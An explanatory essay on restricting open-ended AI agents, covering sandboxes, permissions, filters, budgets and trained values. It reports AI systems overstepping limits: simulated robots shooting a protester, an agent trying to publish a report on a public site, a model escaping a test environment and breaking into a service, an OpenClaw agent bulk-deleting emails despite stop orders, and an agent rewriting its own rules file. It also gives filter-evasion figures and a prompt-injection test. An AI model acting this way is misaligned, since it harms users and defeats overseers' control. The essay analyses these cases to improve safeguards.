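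Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Those refusals are 7% of the trials, so the 97% in Downing's title must count attempts differently. The result resembles what Kumar and colleagues found in the browser, though these models are much newer. AutoRT's last safeguard was a person who declined to carry out a bad proposal, and these results suggest that a model controlling the robot would be a poor replacement for that person.

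Both tests use assigned tasks. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) comes closer to goals that a robot sets for itself. The simulated robot's only job is to deliver a package, but something unexpected happens on the way. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. When Gemini 4 Neon came across someone assaulting a warehouse employee, it shot the attacker in two thirds of its 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

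Shooting the protester served the delivery, but stopping the attacker was a new goal that nobody had assigned. Asimov's clause about inaction would encourage that kind of goal, so AutoRT's designers may have been wise to leave the clause out. Without a gun in the scene, the same model could have formed the same intention and done much less harm. The differences between models suggest that training can prevent this behaviour, at least in these scenes.

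### Weak arms, slow wheels and flat batteries

Robots have physical limits that web agents don't have. They can lift only so much, reach only so far and run only until the battery is empty. A robot that can't lift anything heavier than a book can't steal heavy furniture, however good its plan is. These limits are implicit restrictions, like the lack of a copper sword in Minecraft, and an agent can't remove them by persuasion.

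A robot's physical limits restrict tasks by how much effort they take, not by how much harm they could do. A weight limit may stop a robot from moving a sofa, which is mostly harmless, but not from picking up a knife. A battery limits how long a robot can pursue a goal without recharging, but knocking over a candle takes only a second. Lack of skill also prevents harmless and dangerous tasks alike. RT-2 failed at more than 95% of its tasks in AutoRT's buildings, and would presumably have failed at most dangerous ones too, for the same reason that a weak web agent in *Just Do It!?* rarely finished the damage it started.

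These restrictions are weakening quickly. AutoRT's robots had one arm and attempted one short manipulation at a time. Gemini Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid, which can walk, crouch and use five-fingered hands to tie knots. Its tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. EconoTimes reports that in a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded at 96% of pick-and-pack operations. That figure is not directly comparable with RT-2's 4.7%, because a factory job with known parts is much easier than the tasks a language model proposes in an unfamiliar kitchen. In July, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) still described dexterity as lagging.

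An agent is also no longer limited to one robot body. Parada reports that a version of the model that runs on the robot itself can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. An agent that can't do a task today may therefore be able to do it once its hardware changes, even with the same goals and prompt.

AutoRT's constitution shows how this could go wrong. One embodiment rule gives opening a bottle as an example of something the robot can't do with a single arm. Someone moving the system to a two-armed robot would naturally delete that rule because it would no longer be true. But none of the safety rules mentions chemicals, so the deletion would also remove the most specific obstacle to opening a bottle of bleach. Only the general ban on injuring people would remain, and the model would have to infer that it applied.

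Speed affects the other safeguards too. Parada lists it as something the robots still need to improve. The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², so an arm that moves twice as fast carries four times as much energy. If a supervisor needs one second to react, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre before the supervisor can stop it, while one moving at two metres per second travels two metres. One person could watch three to five of AutoRT's robots partly because they had only one arm each and did one thing at a time. Faster robots with longer tasks would need either more supervisors or a reliable automatic stop.

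## Written rules, filters and budgets as replacements

AutoRT needed written rules for limits that Minecraft had imposed without them, and it still relied on a person to refuse the bad tasks that got through. Developers can also replace a sandbox by checking each action, capping the agent's budget, keeping it close to behaviour they already trust, or widening its access in stages. How well a restriction works depends largely on how it handles goals that nobody anticipated.

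### Goals that nobody foresaw

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Users assign the agent's tasks, but it came up with this plan itself. A filter blocked the attempt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The plan would have failed in a sandbox with no internet connection because the agent could not have reached the site. A list of prohibitions would have stopped it only if someone had thought to ban public sites, while a list of permissions would have stopped it unless someone had allowed that site.

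A list of permissions allows only the goals on it, while a list of prohibitions allows every goal except those on it. A goal that nobody considered is on neither list, so the first blocks it and the second allows it. A sandbox works like a list of permissions, since it allows only what its designers built. The difference matters most for open-ended agents, because their purpose is to produce goals that nobody considered.

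In practice, permissions lie between a sandbox and a list of prohibitions, because people usually permit actions rather than goals, and an agent can combine permitted actions in unforeseen ways. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, give an example in which one company agent reads payroll data, a second uses the data in a budget report, and a third sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, but together they leak employees' salaries to the customer.

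Permissions can also be too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule permitting shell commands, and many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost everything a computer can do. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for approval with an automatic check, ignores the broadest rules. But Anthropic has to list which rules are too broad, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

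### What each restriction catches

*Position*, a 2026 paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes several restrictions for open-ended agents. The table compares them with restrictions already in use.

| Restriction | What it checks | What it blocks | What it misses | Cost in novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task filter | The wording of a proposed goal | Goals that look harmful or impossible | Harm that appears only once the agent acts | Loses odd but harmless goals |
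| Written principles | Whatever the model applies them to | Breaches that the model recognises | Situations that the model misreads | Small if there are few principles |
| Permissions on actions | Each action before it happens | Actions that nobody has allowed | Harmful combinations of allowed actions | New tools have to wait for approval |
| Spending or novelty budget | Money, attempts or amount of change | Large losses and sudden jumps | Cheap harm and gradual drift | Ends slow searches early |
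| Staying near safe behaviour | Distance from behaviour known to be safe | Unfamiliar behaviour | Dangerous behaviour that looks familiar | Large |
| Access in stages | Results from the previous stage | Failures that appear early | Failures that need the real setting | Mostly delay |

A cautious task filter can discard a lot, as InSTA's did when it rejected many suitable websites. Written principles discard less because they can apply to new situations without banning whole categories. Sheth and colleagues recommend them for actions an agent should never take, but acknowledge that the principles cannot capture every unsafe behaviour.

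OpenAgentFlow enforces permissions on actions by converting every click, tool call and message into a standard record and checking that record before the action runs. It first applies fixed rules, then looks for protected information in outgoing data. For example, it can detect a phone number from the contacts list in the text of an email, even if a different agent wrote the email. Unclear cases go to slower checks of what the action means. On a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, the system caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. It has no effect on actions that bypass its checkpoint.

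A spending budget limits how much an agent can lose but does little to restrict what it can do. For example, the AI Village's false emails to charities cost almost nothing to send. Sheth and colleagues also suggest novelty budgets, which limit how much each new output can differ from the last. These give people time to understand each change, but an agent that changes by at most *b* per step can still end up *nb* away from its starting point after *n* steps.

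Keeping exploration near known safe behaviour has a similar problem. In its simplest form, the agent may try a behaviour *g* only if some safe behaviour *k* is close enough:

*d*(*g*, *k*) ≤ ε

Here *d* measures how different the two behaviours are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. If every behaviour that goes well joins the safe set, the agent can gradually wander anywhere, but if the set never grows, the agent soon runs out of new things to try.

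The measure of distance is also hard to choose. For a robot arm, it could use speed and position. In language, "archive the old emails" and "delete the old emails" differ by one word but have very different effects. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk in such cases. Hughes and colleagues hope that methods for safe exploration and for limiting side effects will also work in open-ended search.

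### Counting the misses

An invented example shows what a small error rate can mean. Suppose a goal generator proposes 100,000 goals, 5% of them are harmful, and the task filter misses 3% of the harmful ones:

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 150

The agent therefore accepts 150 harmful goals. In a sandbox, the filter would make the same 150 mistakes without harming anyone outside.

A sandbox limits an agent's goals only while the agent stays inside it. In August 2026, Meta became the third major AI company to disclose that an agent had got out of a test environment, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Uh-Oh. Which Company's AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?* (Pearl, 2026) reports that a testing company had accidentally given Meta's model internet access and that the model broke into another company's service.

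The number of misses grows in proportion to the number of goals. With a million goals, the filter would miss 1,500 harmful ones, and its miss rate would have to fall to 0.3% to get back to 150. The filter also reduces novelty. If it wrongly rejects 2% of the 95,000 harmless goals in the original example, the agent loses 1,900 of them.

A miss rate of 3% is optimistic for many situations. The table applies rates from actual tests to the 5,000 harmful goals in the example. The tests involved actions rather than goals, so the last column is only a rough guide.

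| Who or what checked | Test cases | Missed | Misses per 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow | Public benchmark | 3.4% | 170 |
| Auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 550 |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 850 |
| Auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 4,050 |
| Paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 86% | 4,320 |

The 81% miss rate comes from an independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In its tasks, the user's intention was clear but the exact target or possible damage was not. Many of the misses were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Among the actions its filter examined, the miss rate was still 70%. A filter's miss rate therefore depends heavily on the kinds of actions it checks, and an open-ended agent will keep producing new ones.

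A second filter helps only if it catches harmful goals that the first one misses. If it also misses 3%, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, the expected number of harmful goals that get through both falls from 150 to 4.5. The number stays at 150 if both filters miss the same goals.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937 and missed 116. If the testers' errors were independent of auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught six, so adding human review to auto mode would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

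Errors can also be correlated over time. Suppose the filter's 3% miss rate comes entirely from one kind of harmful goal that it always accepts. Many open-ended agents build new goals on earlier successes, so they may propose more and more goals of this kind. If these goals grow from 3% to 30% of the harmful goals proposed, the filter will accept 1,500 harmful goals instead of 150, even though it hasn't changed.

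An agent may also reword a rejected goal and try again. If each wording of a harmful goal has an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 26% (1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>), and about 1,300 of the 5,000 goals get through. Auto mode reduces this risk by returning control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### Safe now, unsafe later

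The example assumes that the share of harmful goals stays at 5%. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system's early output is a poor guide to what it will produce later. They define the estimated risk of a future output *A* as:

*R*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*<sub>*t*</sub>]

Here *h*(*A*) is the harm the output would do, and *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is what an observer has learned by time *t*. The output is acceptable if its estimated risk is at most some threshold ε. A safety certificate issued at time *t* fails if one later output is acceptable but a still later one is not:

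*R*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*<sub>*t*′</sub>) ≤ ε and *R*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*<sub>*t**</sub>) > ε, where *t* < *t*′ < *t**

An agent might write 50 harmless programs and then one that deletes a customer's database. A single evaluation at the start would not be enough, so Sheth and colleagues call for tests and oversight that continue and change with the system.

The formula covers only the case where the observer can already tell that the later output is too dangerous, because both risk estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*. It would be worse if the estimate stayed below ε while the actual harm was far above it.

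Sheth and colleagues also argue that new outputs become harder to predict. This is a good reason to repeat safety checks, but it does not mean that a system which passes them will later become dangerous, because unpredictable outputs need not be harmful. XLand, for example, can generate surprising maps indefinitely without hurting anyone.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They support this with a diagram and one example, OpenClaw, the agent platform that OpenLife used. OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its registry grew to over 5,400 add-ons. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures don't measure the novelty of anything the agents produced, and the paper has no slower platform for comparison. The example fits the claim,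 but it also fits the simpler view that rushed software has security holes.

Some of Anthropic's figures count against the strict version of the claim. Business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than those who did not. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may partly explain these results, but faster work was not obviously less safe.

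A weaker version of the trade-off is well supported: making a given filter more permissive makes it somewhat less safe, although a better filter could block fewer harmless actions and also miss fewer dangerous ones. Auto mode's filter has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones in the set of 52. With both stages, the filter blocks 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of dangerous ones.

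*Position* also answers three opposing views:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in controlled settings may not last in open-ended ones, and that groups can also amplify failures.
- Open-ended methods can make AI safer, for instance by generating varied attacks to test it. They agree, but point out that the same methods can produce failures outside the range that anyone has tested.
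- Restrictions may be ineffective, or so tight that they remove the benefits. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development.

The last reply is hard to reconcile with their statement that the risks must be addressed before further development. Their more specific advice is easier to defend. They would allow more exploration in art and games, and less where failures could be severe or irreversible.

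### Restrictions that weaken with use

A restriction can also stop working while its wording stays the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that consult saved notes on how they completed earlier tasks. They tested seven language models without changing their weights. In one experiment, each agent built up notes from the 812 harmless tasks in WebArena, the collection of private website copies, and then faced harmful tasks from BrowserART. In a household test, the agents practised on 269 harmless chores and then received 269 dangerous ones.

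| Model | Harmful browser tasks, before → after | Dangerous chores, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The percentages show how often the agents carried out the harmful task. The other three models also got worse on both tests, and all seven got worse on a third test of web safety, by two to seven percentage points.

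In a version where agents kept adding notes as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of about the same length, the rate was 38%, so longer prompts did not cause the rise. Giving the agent more notes at once also made it less safe. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the notes, which described how to get things done, pushed the agents towards acting rather than refusing.

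Some earlier responses were safe only because the agent couldn't format its answers correctly. In 18% to 39% of the household test cases where notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, depending on the model, the main cause was that the notes helped the agent with formatting.

These results help with a question that the study by Liang and colleagues left open. Harmless practice in WebArena, a sandbox, was enough to make agents less careful with harmful tasks elsewhere, though the later tests were also controlled. It is less clear how far the agents' caution declines. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on the third test rose only from about 52% to just over 55%.

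Zhao and colleagues then added notes from 50 harmful tasks. Notes about carrying out those tasks made GPT-4o less safe, while notes about refusing them largely prevented the decline. But the refusal notes also led the agent to turn down harmless tasks, so it completed fewer of them.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent ignored a restriction set by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. The same routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

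Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to give the model room to continue. Yue says her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. In a screenshot described by Willison (2026), she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then tells it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

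The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent didn't obey three new messages. The software may not have passed them on while the agent was busy. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

Whatever the cause, read-only access would have prevented the damage. The agent only needed to read the emails to make suggestions, and it could not have deleted any even if it forgot the instruction. Systems like OpenAgentFlow apply the same principle more widely by keeping rules and records outside the agent's own memory.

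After the incident, the agent saved the instruction to ask first as a permanent rule. A saved rule is more durable than a chat message, but the model still has to read and follow it. An agent may also be able to change the files that hold its rules. Sheth and colleagues describe a report of another OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to the file defining its behaviour. Nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks.

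The incident also shows how giving an agent access in stages can mislead. Yue tested the agent before giving it her real email, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. CoinRun's agents had a similar problem because the coin was in the same place in every training level. A trial stage is useful only if it varies whatever will change later, which may be size, duration or the people involved.

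It is easy to underestimate how errors accumulate over long tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it completes five steps without a mistake 77% of the time, but 20 steps only 36%.

Human approval can weaken too. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests. Many people had probably stopped reading the requests.

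### Trained values instead of rules

A rule covers only the cases its author thought of, whereas a model trained to have good values might recognise a harmful goal that nobody had listed. This is a strong argument for relying on training, especially for open-ended agents, whose future goals are unknown.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether text hidden in websites and files could trick agents into harmful actions. In the test, the choice of model made more difference than whether a filter was used. With no filter, the newest Claude models carried out the attacker's instructions in 0.09% of attempts on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 19.03% of attempts without a filter and 5.83% with one. The test measured how well models resist an attacker's instructions, so it doesn't show whether they choose good goals for themselves.

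The study by Zhao and colleagues is evidence on the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted harmful browser tasks better than the other six models, but notes about harmless work still raised its rate of compliance with them by a third, although its training had not changed. Values that hold in one context may weaken in another, and they are harder to inspect than permissions. Anyone can check whether an agent has read-only access to an inbox, but testing whether it would respect the owner's wishes takes many trials, and it might still behave differently in a new situation.

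In practice, the two approaches overlap, because auto mode's filter is a language model and depends on training as well as on its more than 20 written rules. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. More rules about dangerous commands would not fix that, because the difficulty is working out what the user meant.

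Training is probably the best protection against goals that nobody foresaw. Permissions are more dependable for irreversible actions that people can identify in advance, such as deleting data or spending money. Developers can use both, and a failure of one is less serious if the other still works.

### Do limits defeat the purpose?

Open-ended search is useful because it can find things that nobody knew to look for. A filter that rejects strange goals may remove some that would have led to useful discoveries, and a rule that keeps an agent near familiar behaviour limits exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, asking whether people could predictably control the creativity of open-ended systems and still benefit from it.

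Budgets can be just as damaging. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A limit of 100,000 iterations would have stopped the search a tenth of the way through, perhaps before it found anything useful.

But testing a packing method on a computer doesn't affect anyone else, so FunSearch could safely try a million of them. A developer can let an agent search freely in a contained environment and apply strict limits only when it tries to send, buy, publish or delete something. Sheth and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for high-stakes uses while oversight improves. So the objection applies strongly to novelty budgets and filters on ideas, but much less to permissions for outside actions.

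This solution doesn't suit searches that depend on how other people respond. An agent can test a packing method on its own, but it has to offer its book to strangers to find out whether they will buy it. Those strangers become part of the experiment, so limiting contact with them also limits what the agent can learn.
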